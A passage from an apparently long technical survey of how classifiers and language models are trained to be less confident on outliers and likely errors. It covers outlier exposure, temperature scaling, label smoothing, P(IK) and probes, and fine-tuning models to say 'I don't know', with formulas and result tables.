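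One SQuAD paragraph describes how Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. Asked what Tesla spent the money on, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Another paragraph says where each of two Super Bowl teams practised. The program first deleted the team name "Broncos" from the question. Without that name the question has no single answer, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

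Crowdworkers checked whether the shortened inputs really were nonsense, using 200 examples per task that the model had got right. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating the test after the retraining described below.

| Task | People's accuracy, full input | Shortened input | Shortened input, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
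| SNLI, "neither" | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

People did much worse on most of the shortened inputs, while the model gave the same answers as before because the inputs were shortened in a way that preserved them. The exception was inputs whose correct answer was "neither", where people's accuracy fell by less than three points. This is probably because a fragment that asserts nothing neither follows from the first sentence nor contradicts it, so the model's answer was defensible there. In a second test, workers saw a shortened input beside a version with the same number of words deleted at random, and their preferences split almost evenly on most tasks.

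The SQuAD model behaved much the same at every stage of training, so its confidence did not come from training for too long. The problem was also not limited to one network. When Feng and colleagues gave shortened SNLI inputs to a different model, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time.

They then retrained the models with the shortened inputs as a second training set. The measure they used was entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option has the same. The training program maximised

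Σ log p(right answer | full input) + λ Σ H(prediction on shortened input),

where λ sets how much the shortened inputs count. It was small, 0.001 for the two text tasks.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed about the same, at 78.0% on SQuAD (from 77.4%), 85.7% on SNLI and 61.5% on VQA. The deletion program now stopped earlier, leaving an average of 5.0 words of a SQuAD question, 2.2 of an SNLI sentence and 2.9 of a VQA question. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", for which the model's confidence was 0.52. People also found the new shortened inputs easier in four of the table's five rows.

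As a control, the researchers retrained the models on inputs cut to the same lengths by deleting words at random. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the remainders, so training on short, broken questions was not enough. The deletion program picks out inputs on which the model is wrongly confident, which is presumably where the entropy term has the most to correct.

The evidence is still indirect. A longer remainder means that the model needs more of the question to reach an answer, which is desirable, but the researchers didn't set a threshold and count how many bad inputs it blocked. The improvement was also much smaller on SNLI than on SQuAD.

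### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a cheaper source of inputs, which was any large collection of real text that has nothing to do with the task. They called these texts outliers. Their loss for a classifier with K labels is

average of −log p(right label | x) over training inputs x + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p(label k | x′) over outliers x′.

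The term after λ is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution, which gives every label probability 1/K, and the classifier's prediction. It is smallest when the prediction is uniform.

Suppose a classifier with three labels gives an outlier the logits (4, 0, 0). Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018, and the outlier loss is 2.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the uniform value of 0.333, which gives (0.63, −0.32, −0.32). Subtracting the gradient from the logits gives (3.37, 0.32, 0.32), which lowers the top probability to about 0.91 and the loss to 2.13. Repeating this four more times lowers the top probability to 0.82, 0.68, 0.56 and then 0.48.

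The entropy term that Feng and colleagues used serves the same purpose but works more slowly at first. On the logits (4, 0, 0), its gradient is only (0.14, −0.07, −0.07), and one step lowers the top probability from 0.965 to 0.957. As a prediction approaches certainty, the entropy gradient shrinks, while the cross-entropy gradient grows slightly. Cross-entropy is therefore better for inputs on which a classifier is very confident and very wrong.

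In real training, the program changes weights that process both kinds of input. The ordinary loss raises confidence on film reviews, while the outlier loss lowers it on everything else. Both losses can be low only if the classifier learns features that distinguish film reviews from other text, which it didn't need to minimize the ordinary loss alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on three text classifiers. One sorted posts into the 20 Newsgroups topics, one sorted questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), and one judged whether film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) were positive or negative. All were small recurrent networks (GRUs), trained for five passes over the data and then for two more with outliers, with λ set to 1. The outliers were sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The test used ten other sources, including image captions,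 emails, blogs and restaurant reviews, to check whether the classifiers would also be unsure about kinds of text not used as outliers in training.

The researchers set each threshold so that 90% of the test outliers fell below it, then measured the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate inputs that also fell below it.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary training | False alarms, outlier exposure | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, outlier exposure |
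|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 0.821 | 0.993 |
| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 0.616 | 0.893 |

AUROC here measures how well confidence separates legitimate inputs from outliers, whether or not the classifier labelled the legitimate ones correctly. Before the training, a user who blocked 90% of outliers from the SST classifier could let it judge only a quarter of genuine film reviews. After the training, it could judge nearly three quarters. Lowering confidence equally on all inputs could not have produced this improvement.

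A two-label classifier that has learned to be completely unsure about an input still assigns each label a confidence of 0.5, although neither label is right. Hendrycks and colleagues' simplest fix is to rescale the confidence p as (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of labels, so that 1/K becomes 0 and 1 stays the same. This improved the calibration of image classifiers when half of the test inputs were outliers. It doesn't change the ranking of inputs by confidence for a single classifier.

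The uniform target has a cost of its own, since it works by shrinking the gaps between logits. *AOE* (2026) derives this from the gradient, names it "over-softening", and proposes recalibrating the labels that training assigns to outliers. An earlier revision by Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added a term that ties confidence on legitimate inputs to accuracy. Its loss is

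ordinary loss + λ₁ (training accuracy − average confidence on training inputs)² + λ₂ Σ |1/K − p(label k | x′)|,

where the last sum covers all labels and outliers. The squared term penalises a classifier that becomes either too timid or too bold on its own subject. With the same GRUs and the same outliers, false alarms fell from 4.9% to 0.6% on 20 Newsgroups and from 27.3% to 17.9% on SST, and stayed at 0.8% on TREC.

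The researchers measured the effects of the two added terms separately only on images. On an image task with 100 labels, the uniform target alone reduced accuracy from 75.7% to 71.3%, and adding the accuracy term raised it to 73.1%. One weakness of the accuracy term is that it uses training accuracy. An overfitted model is less accurate on new inputs than on its training data, so the term would keep its confidence too high.

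### Making outliers inside BERT

Kong and colleagues' method needs no outside text. BERT turns each word into a vector, and real sentences occupy only a small region, called a manifold, of the space of possible vectors. The method takes the vectors of a training text, adds a little random noise, and moves them a fixed distance in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. Earlier work on adversarial inputs found that this direction tends to lead off the manifold. Training then penalises the classifier for being confident on the resulting vectors, which correspond to no real text.

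A second kind of artificial input is meant to stay on the manifold. The program moves one training text a very small distance so that BERT's hidden features for it become more like those of another text, and mixes their labels in the ratio 9 to 1. If the first is about hockey and the second about space, the target becomes 90% hockey and 10% space. This discourages certainty on ordinary inputs too. The full objective is

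ordinary loss + λ_on × (distance between mixed labels and predictions on the manifold) − λ_off × (entropy of predictions off the manifold),

and the researchers set both λs to 1.

On 20 Newsgroups, expected calibration error fell from 11.6% to 4.4%, compared with 8.2% for temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed at 84.5%. To measure outlier detection, the researchers averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over thresholds from 0 to 0.5. They chose this measure because AUROC ignores the level of confidence.

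| Trained on | Outliers | Ordinary BERT | Temperature scaling | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Film reviews | 21.7 | 32.6 | 63.9 |
| 15 of its topics | The other 5 topics | 2.7 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Scientific abstracts | News | 49.8 | 53.3 | 71.1 |
| 100 of their fields | The other 34 fields | 23.1 | 28.1 | 35.6 |

Temperature scaling raised the first score by 11 points because more outliers fell below 0.5, even though it can hardly tell outliers from other inputs. Part of any gain on this score may therefore come from lower confidence on all inputs. The gain from 32.6 to 63.9 is probably too large to be explained by that alone, particularly as calibration on legitimate inputs improved at the same time.

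The researchers also tested each half of the method alone. With only the off-manifold penalty, the score for film reviews was 55.4 and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.9%. With only the mixed labels, the best score was 43.9. If the program moves the vectors too little, the artificial outliers closely resemble real texts and the classifier becomes underconfident on legitimate inputs. If it moves them too far, the classifier learns little about outliers it might encounter.

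### Outliers written by a language model

These experiments used models that are tiny by today's standards. Modern language models are a new source of outliers because they can write them on request. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 70B to write texts unlike the training data, then used those texts to train classifiers built on Llama 2 13B. One classifier judged whether online comments were toxic (Civil Comments), and another whether chatbot replies were unethical (a category of BeaverTails).

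They gave the classifier a third label for outliers instead of a uniform target. Confidence in each of the original K labels can then fall below 1/K, since the extra label can take all the probability. Hendrycks and colleagues had found such a label less effective than a uniform target, but they used different outliers and models.

The next table shows the share of real outliers that the classifier wrongly accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of legitimate inputs, so lower is better. The last column shows results for the same classifier trained on real outliers from the test source, which a developer would rarely have.

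| Legitimate inputs | Outliers | Ordinary confidence | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | School maths problems | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Online comments | Toxic statements from another dataset | 92.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Unethical or safe replies | School maths problems | 91.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Unethical or safe replies | Replies about sex, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
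| Unethical or safe replies | Hateful and discriminatory replies | 93.4% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

The ordinary toxicity classifier tended to be more confident about maths problems than about the comments it was trained on (its AUROC was 0.41, below chance). Using a larger, newer model did not solve this problem by itself.

The perfect scores on maths are less impressive than they look, because the researchers generated a separate set of outliers for each kind they expected, and the set for maths consisted of synthetic maths problems. There was some transfer, however, as a classifier trained on outliers that resembled toxic statements and maths problems also caught every programming task, though its training data included none.

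Adding the third label can also make the classifier worse at its original task. For replies about sex, drugs and weapons, accuracy on legitimate inputs fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Training on real outliers also reduced it, to 73.5%, so the main cause is that the classes are hard to separate, rather than poor synthetic text. Abbas and colleagues got around this by leaving the original classifier alone and training a second copy only to recognise outliers. With film reviews as the outliers, this pair let through 8.1% of them and kept the toxicity classifier's accuracy at 92.0%, whereas the single three-label classifier let through 10.2% and scored 90.0%.

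They also measured selective prediction directly by withholding the 20% of inputs that looked most like outliers in a mixture of online comments and toxic statements from the other dataset. This removed 60% of the real outliers, compared with 34% when they used DICE, a score computed from the ordinary classifier.

Synthetic outliers can also help in training chatbots. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the chatbot's replies. The open reward model Starling-RM-7B picks the better of two replies 98% of the time in ordinary chat but only 58% of the time in mathematics and code. Abbas and colleagues froze its weights and trained a single added layer on its last hidden state to recognise mathematics and code. The layer was right 94.8% of the time with synthetic outliers and 95.2% with real ones. A developer could then discard the reward model's scores on those inputs. The added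 layer is effectively a probe, and it leaves the reward model's own scores unchanged.

### The choice of outliers

All of these methods except Kong and colleagues' require someone to decide in advance what the classifier should doubt. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, by Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), names the lack of representative outliers as a major challenge in the field. Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived, because a classifier's probabilities indicate which known label fits best, not whether any of them fits.

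They support this with two kinds of failure. Some legitimate inputs are ambiguous and get low confidence, and some outliers get high confidence. Only the second is much of an objection to abstention. A detector that flags an ambiguous photograph as foreign is wrong about where it came from, but withholding the answer may still be right. Abstention is supposed to prevent confident answers on outliers, and Li and colleagues show that such answers are common in text. They trained BART, a language model of BERT's generation, on MultiNLI, a dataset with the same three labels as SNLI. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI, the model also accepted more than 95% of SNLI and more than 92% of QNLI, a dataset for judging whether a sentence answers a question.

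The SNLI result is weaker evidence than the QNLI one because a model trained on MultiNLI can judge SNLI fairly well. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift. In a background shift, the style or subject changes but the labels still apply, as when a film-review classifier reads restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label are different, as when a new class appears. The paper counts unanswerable questions as semantic shifts.

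They compared softmax confidence from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with a GPT-2 score that measures how predictable a text's words are. Softmax confidence was better on news stories from unseen categories, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.60, but the GPT-2 score was better on background shifts. When the classifier was trained on short film reviews and the outliers were Yelp reviews, the GPT-2 score reached 0.99 and softmax confidence only 0.58. But the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, slightly more than on its own test set, so its confidence was justified. A detector that blocked those reviews would have discarded correct answers.

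Outlier exposure is open to this criticism. Yelp was one of the ten test sources for the SST classifier, and false alarms on Yelp reviews fell from 82.0% to 11.3%. This counts as one of the method's best results on the benchmark, but it means the classifier learned to doubt the kind of reviews that a similar classifier could judge well. In tests on images by Li et al., a classifier trained with outlier exposure lost more than 10% in accuracy on pictures whose appearance had changed but whose labels still applied. Kong et al. and Abbas et al. report accuracy only on inputs like the training data, so the size of the effect on text is unclear.

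Studies disagree on how similar the training outliers must be to those the classifier meets later. Hendrycks and colleagues found that they need not be similar. A classifier of house numbers became less confident on emojis after training with ordinary photographs as outliers, and in the SST experiment, books from Project Gutenberg worked as well as Wikipedia. Variety and realism mattered more. When they used images with added random noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. Li and colleagues report that similarity does matter when the classifier has an extra "outlier" label. They trained an image classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

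How close the test outliers are to the legitimate inputs helps reconcile the two results. Classifiers can easily learn to detect far outliers, such as maths problems among online comments, from almost any varied collection of examples. They may not even need special training, as Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which language models detected far outliers better before fine-tuning on the task than after it. Near outliers are much harder to detect. In the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, special training did not help a classifier of 365 kinds of scene detect 69 other kinds, with a false-alarm rate of 87.3% before and 87.5% after. Kong and colleagues had difficulty detecting unseen newsgroup topics, and Abbas and colleagues had difficulty detecting other kinds of harmful reply.

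Using a language model to write outliers does not automatically solve this. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) found the reverse problem with images. It showed a multimodal model the legitimate images and asked for outliers, but the suggestions were too close to those images to prepare the detector for far outliers. The paper needed separate procedures for near and far outliers.

For abstention, the most important training examples are unanswerable questions that closely resemble answerable ones. The question about Robert Oppenheimer and the Spanish attack differs from a good question by two words, and training on unrelated Wikipedia sentences, however many, would not teach a model to doubt it. Shortened questions like those of Feng and colleagues, or the deliberately unanswerable ones in SQuAD 2.0, are much closer to what is needed. Arora and colleagues note that outlier exposure also helped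 with question answering in Kamath and colleagues' work on questions from unfamiliar sources.

Generative models raise a further difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues tried their method on small language models trained on newspaper text, which they pushed towards a uniform prediction for every next word of a Wikipedia article. False alarms fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a model that predicted words, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for one that predicted letters. The method would not suit a chatbot, which should predict Wikipedia well and has seen nearly every kind of text. Being unsure of the next word is also different from being unsure of a fact. When a chatbot invents a birthday, the question is not an outlier, because it reads like the ones that the model answers correctly.

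## How can a model be trained to be less confident in its own likely errors?

To lower a model's confidence in its errors on ordinary questions, a developer has to find those errors by running the model on questions with known answers and grading the results. Two older methods skip this step and lower confidence on every answer. They are common and take little compute, but one of them can make selective prediction worse.

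### Lowering confidence on every answer

Temperature scaling leaves the weights alone and divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax:

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)]

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits, which flattens the probabilities. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average loss on labelled examples held back from training. The top option stays the same at any T, so accuracy doesn't change.

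With two options, the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T)), where the gap is the difference between the two logits. An input with a larger gap therefore has higher confidence at every T, so the ranking never changes. With three options, the ranking can change because the third logit also affects the top probability. For example, inputs with logits of (10, 9, 0) and (10, 8, 8) have top probabilities of 0.731 and 0.787 at T = 1, but 0.620 and 0.576 at T = 2, so their order reverses. Such swaps are a side effect of the arithmetic and can move an error up the ranking as easily as down.

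A single constant works well when a model is overconfident on all kinds of questions. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that an Anthropic model fine-tuned on human preferences was badly calibrated on three sets of questions, and that T = 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on all three. But the best T can vary with the questions. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) arrived at T = 1.35 using one group of question sets. On a second group, that value made the model's high confidences too low, and 1.13 would have been almost ideal.

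Label smoothing lowers confidence during training. Normally the target is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. Smoothing takes a share α of the target from the right label and spreads it evenly over all K labels. With three labels and α = 0.1, the targets become 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033, so the loss rises again once the model's probability for the right label exceeds 0.933. Smoothing often improves accuracy, and many developers of image classifiers use it by default.

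In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that differed only in α. The table has one row for each of four classifiers, which they trained only on photographs and tested on a mixture of 40,000 photographs and 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of object. It covers the most confident tenth of each classifier's answers, about 9,090.

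| Smoothing α | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

Smoothing made the classifiers slightly more accurate when they answered everything, but much less reliable on the answers they were most confident about. When the researchers allowed a risk of 1% on photographs alone, the classifiers trained with smoothing could answer almost nothing.

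The explanation lies in the gradient. Let q be the true chance that the model's top answer is right. Compared with ordinary training, smoothing adds

α(q − 1/K)

to the gradient of the top logit, and training moves the logit in the opposite direction. With four labels and α = 0.1, the extra downward push is 0.065 when the answer has a 90% chance of being right and only 0.005 when it has a 30% chance. Smoothing thus lowers the top logit most where the model deserves its confidence.

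Smoothing would not harm a model that fitted the data perfectly, because it would shrink all the model's confidences by the same rule and keep their order. But real models sometimes give the same confidence to a safe answer and a doubtful one, and smoothing then pushes the safe one below the doubtful one.

Xia and colleagues could undo most of the damage caused by label smoothing without retraining the classifier. They divided each input's logits by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the confidence score. This works because, in a classifier trained with smoothing, errors tend to have larger top logits than right answers with the same softmax probability. The method made little difference to classifiers trained without smoothing.

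The evidence on text is thin. The researchers' only text experiment used a small recurrent network to classify film reviews, with a very strong α of 0.6. Again, the total number of errors fell but the area under the risk-coverage curve grew. Since the explanation depends only on the loss, it should apply to larger text classifiers too. Mixing the labels of two training examples, as Kong and colleagues did with BERT, may carry a similar risk. Xia and colleagues cite image experiments in which a related technique also harmed selective prediction.

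### Penalising errors that outrank right answers

Xin and colleagues addressed the ranking directly, by adding a penalty whenever the classifier is more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. If cᵢ is the softmax response for example i, their loss is

ordinary loss + λ Σ max(0, cᵢ − cⱼ)²,

where the sum covers pairs in which the classifier gets i wrong and j right. A wrong answer at 0.9 and a right one at 0.6 add 0.3² = 0.09, and the gradient lowers the first confidence and raises the second. A wrong answer at 0.5 adds nothing, because the pair is already in the right order.

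Comparing every pair in a large dataset would take too long, so the program compares only examples in the same small training batch. A classifier that has nearly memorised its training data makes few errors on it, which leaves few pairs to learn from. A second version of the method partly avoids this problem by recording errors throughout training, ten times per pass over the data. It then treats the fifth of each batch with the worst error records as wrong answers and the rest as right ones.

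The researchers tested both versions on QNLI, MultiNLI and MRPC, a small dataset for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The next table shows how much the first version changed the area under the risk-coverage curve. LSTM is an older recurrent network, and ALBERT is a variant of BERT that needs less memory.

| Model | MRPC | QNLI | MultiNLI, familiar genres | MultiNLI, new genres |
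|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −7% | −11% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT Base | −8% | −11% | −7% | −6% |
| BERT Large | −24% | −7% | −14% | −8% |
| ALBERT Base | −18% | −15% | −4% | +2% |

Xin and colleagues report an improvement of about 10%, but in each case they chose the better of the two versions using the same data on which they measured the improvement. Across all 16 cases, the first version reduced the area by an average of 8.5% and the second by 6%. These gains are modest, but the method adds little computation to training.

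Better accuracy, which also shrinks the area, isn't the main reason for these gains. The first version changed the accuracy of the two BERT models and ALBERT by less than one percentage point, while the share of pairs in the wrong order fell in most cases, for example from 2.45% to 2.17% for BERT Large on the familiar genres of MultiNLI. By contrast, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of training language models to abstain came largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain.

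Xin and colleagues also tested their method on inputs with no valid label. They removed all "neutral" sentence pairs from the MultiNLI training data but left them in the test, where the classifier should have been unsure about them. The first version reduced BERT Large's area by 21%. But when they labelled every low-confidence pair "neutral", using the best possible threshold, accuracy was 72.7% with the penalty and 72.9% without it, so the penalty did little to help the classifier recognise pairs outside its labels. The smaller area may come mostly from ranking a few very confident errors lower, which helps at low coverage but hardly matters at other thresholds.

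### Comparing whole answers

A generative model needs a version of this training that works on whole answers. Jiang and colleagues used UnifiedQA, a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 model fine-tuned on many sets of questions. For a multiple-choice question, they calculated the probability of each candidate answer from its tokens and rescaled the results to sum to 1. The model gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and the correct answer, "photosynthesis", 0.00 when asked which process produces oxygen and sugar.

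Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answer's text against all other possible text. The researchers instead compared it only with the other candidates, using two losses. If s is the log-probability of an answer, these are

softmax loss = −log [exp s(right) / Σ exp s(candidate)]

margin loss = Σ max(0, τ + s(wrong) − s(right)).

The first sum covers all the candidates and the second only the wrong ones. The softmax loss keeps falling as the right answer's lead grows, however large the lead already is. The margin loss falls to zero once the right answer leads every other candidate by τ, so it doesn't push the model to become more confident beyond that point. After training with the new losses, the model gave 0.83 to "photosynthesis" and 0.14 to "respiration" in the example above.

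The table gives expected calibration error on question sets that the researchers had not used for this training.

| Training | Multiple choice | Harder multiple choice | Answers taken from a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 0.095 | 0.222 | 0.114 |
| Softmax loss | 0.065 | 0.161 | 0.110 |
| Margin loss | 0.057 | 0.144 | 0.112 |

Accuracy changed by no more than about a percentage point. On the harder questions, temperature scaling reduced the margin-trained model's error from 0.144 to 0.075, almost as large a drop as the one from fine-tuning. Much of the original error was therefore general overconfidence, which doesn't take special training to fix.

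The method hardly helped when the answer was a stretch of text from a passage. A program had to pick the candidate answers for these questions, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that these were harder to calibrate than options written by people. They left out free-form answers because they had no good way to grade paraphrases. They report only accuracy and calibration error, so their results don't show whether a confidence threshold would block more errors after the training.

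### Training a second score

All of these methods change the probabilities from which the model chooses its answer. Temperature scaling adjusts them after the model has computed them, and the others change the model's weights. A developer can also leave the model and its answers unchanged and train a separate predictor to estimate whether those answers are right. The estimate can apply to the meaning of an answer rather than to one particular wording.

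The version that takes the least compute uses numbers the model already produces. Jiang and colleagues gave a set of decision trees the model's confidence, how evenly its probability was spread over the candidates, how predictable the question's text was to the model, and the lengths of the question and answer. On the harder multiple-choice questions, this reduced calibration error from 0.144 to 0.088. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced it slightly more. Kamath and colleagues built a similar calibrator for questions from unfamiliar sources.

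Kadavath and colleagues instead trained language models to predict their own success. They studied two scores in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True), which requires no training, is the probability the model assigns to "true" when it is shown a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before writing any answer, of the chance that it will answer the question correctly.

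To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The loss for that question is

−(20/30) log p − (10/30) log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 2/3, the share of right answers. They added an output that produces this one number and fine-tuned the entire model along with it.

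On trivia questions held back from training, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC on arithmetic was even higher, at 0.928, but its scores were poorly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.194. Training on arithmetic and other tasks as well reduced the arithmetic Brier score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, where a model fills in the last word of a passage, training on trivia alone gave an AUROC of only 0.606.

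P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although its training data contained only bare questions and example answers. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

### Probes and low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a whole model just to produce a confidence score takes a lot of compute. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model has to change. They used six open models: three base models of 7 or 13 billion parameters and their chat versions. Each model answered questions from 16 datasets, which gave about 20,000 graded answers. The researchers then trained three kinds of confidence score, each computed from the question and the proposed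 answer.

The simplest was a probe on the hidden states of the last layer, with all of the model's own weights frozen. For the second, they kept the probe and added low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W in place and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

new weights = W + BA.

A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. For the last kind of score, they replaced the probe with a written question asking the model whether the answer was correct. They used LoRA to train the model's reply and took the probability of "yes" as the confidence.

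The test was MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, both in multiple-choice form and with the options removed. On the multiple-choice version, the probe beat methods that use no training. Without the options, good results required changing the hidden states through LoRA, and the written question worked better than the probe. Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained methods and gave almost as much benefit as training on 20,000. The gains became small after about 5,000.

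LoRA training also needed a penalty for moving the model's word predictions away from the original model's. The penalty reduced average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%. AUROC hardly changed, at 70.2% and 71.6%, so the penalty mainly corrected the level of the confidence scores. GPT-3.5 graded the free-form answers and made some errors. Its estimates of a model's accuracy in five subjects differed from people's by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

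On 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task absent from the training data, training again improved ranking but not always calibration. It raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 66% to 85% and cut its calibration error from 70% to 21%. The chat version's AUROC rose from 47% to 70%, but its calibration error also rose, from 53% to 56%. LLaMA-2 7B reached an AUROC of 80%, but it had solved only two of the problems, so that figure means very little.

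### Difficult questions and wrong answers

A second score could work just by recognising subjects in which models often make mistakes, without assessing the answer. Kapoor and colleagues tested this by replacing the answers in their training data with different, incorrect ones while keeping the original grades, so the grades still matched the questions but not the answers. The resulting score was about as good as the probe's but clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. Recognising hard questions therefore explains a good part of the result, but the score trained on the real answers also reflects whether the answer fits the question.

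It is less clear how much the score depends on the particular model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on trivia questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on those that only B did. B's average was 0.48 on the questions that only B answered correctly and 0.41 on those that only A did. Each model gave higher scores to the questions it could answer, but the difference was small, so most of the score seems to measure how hard a question is for models in general.

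Kapoor and colleagues found even less sign of self-knowledge. Mistral 7B was better at predicting LLaMA-2 7B's errors than LLaMA-2 7B was. A small classifier that used only a general-purpose numerical summary of the text did about as well as the probe. So a developer who can't see inside a closed model can still collect its answers, grade them and train an open model to predict its errors.

Probes that see only the question may be weaker still. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probes made a prediction only when their confidence was high enough. They predicted whether the model would answer or abstain on 44% of the questions in SelfAware, and more than 90% of those predictions were correct. But they failed to predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice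 question wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the model lacking the knowledge needed to predict this.

That seems to conflict with Kapoor and colleagues' success with a probe on multiple-choice questions. Their probe may have worked because it had access to the proposed answer and was a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. A model's hidden states can also show what it is about to do without showing whether that is correct. A probe that predicts abstention accurately may therefore reproduce the model's bad decisions about when to abstain.

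### Using the score to withhold answers

Withholding answers based on a good second score can remove most errors, but it also removes many right answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) used a reward model, trained to judge each step of a solution, both to choose among attempted solutions to school mathematics problems and to decide which answers to withhold. Without abstention, 14.1% of the final answers were wrong. Withholding the 30% with the lowest scores reduced the error rate among the rest to 2.7%, and withholding half reduced it to 1.5%.

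Out of 1,000 problems, the original system would get 141 wrong. Withholding 300 answers would remove about 122 of those errors, along with 178 right answers. Withholding another 200 would remove only about 11 more errors and 189 more right answers. Withholding the first 300 would be worthwhile if an error did more harm than losing about one and a half right answers, but for the next 200 that threshold rises to about 17.

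## How can a language model be taught by example to say "I don't know"?

A separate score can block an answer, but someone has to compute it and choose a threshold. Alternatively, the model can be fine-tuned on examples that answer some questions with "I don't know", so that it learns to decline without outside help. Those questions are difficult to choose. If they include ones the model could have answered, it learns to withhold right answers, and if they leave out ones it knows nothing about, it learns to guess.

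### Turning wrong answers into training examples

The usual procedure starts from questions with known answers. The developer has the model answer each one, once or several times, and marks the questions it gets wrong or answers inconsistently. The developer then replaces the true answer to each marked question with "I don't know" and leaves the other answers unchanged. Fine-tuning on these targets uses the ordinary loss, −log p for each target token.

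Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning encourages models to make up answers. When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, one of their models answered "Lyon" (he died in Paris). A training example with the answer "Paris" can't build on anything the model already knows about him, so it may mainly teach the model to answer such questions with the name of a city.

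They tried two kinds of target. The first is the replacement just described, with 16 different phrases such as "It is impossible to know". The second, their main method, keeps the true answer for every question and adds a question about whether the model is sure of its answer. This is followed by "I am sure" if the model had originally been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.

The models were OpenLLaMA 3B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, all from 2023 and weak by today's standards. One experiment trained them on 5,575 questions from ParaRel, a set of simple facts about people and places, and another on 2,448 exam questions from MMLU. Half of the subjects in each set appeared only in the test. The table shows LLaMA 13B's results after training with replaced answers.

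| Test questions | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Original model's accuracy on the same questions | Original model's accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 44.0% | 87.1% | 78.5% | 41.5% |
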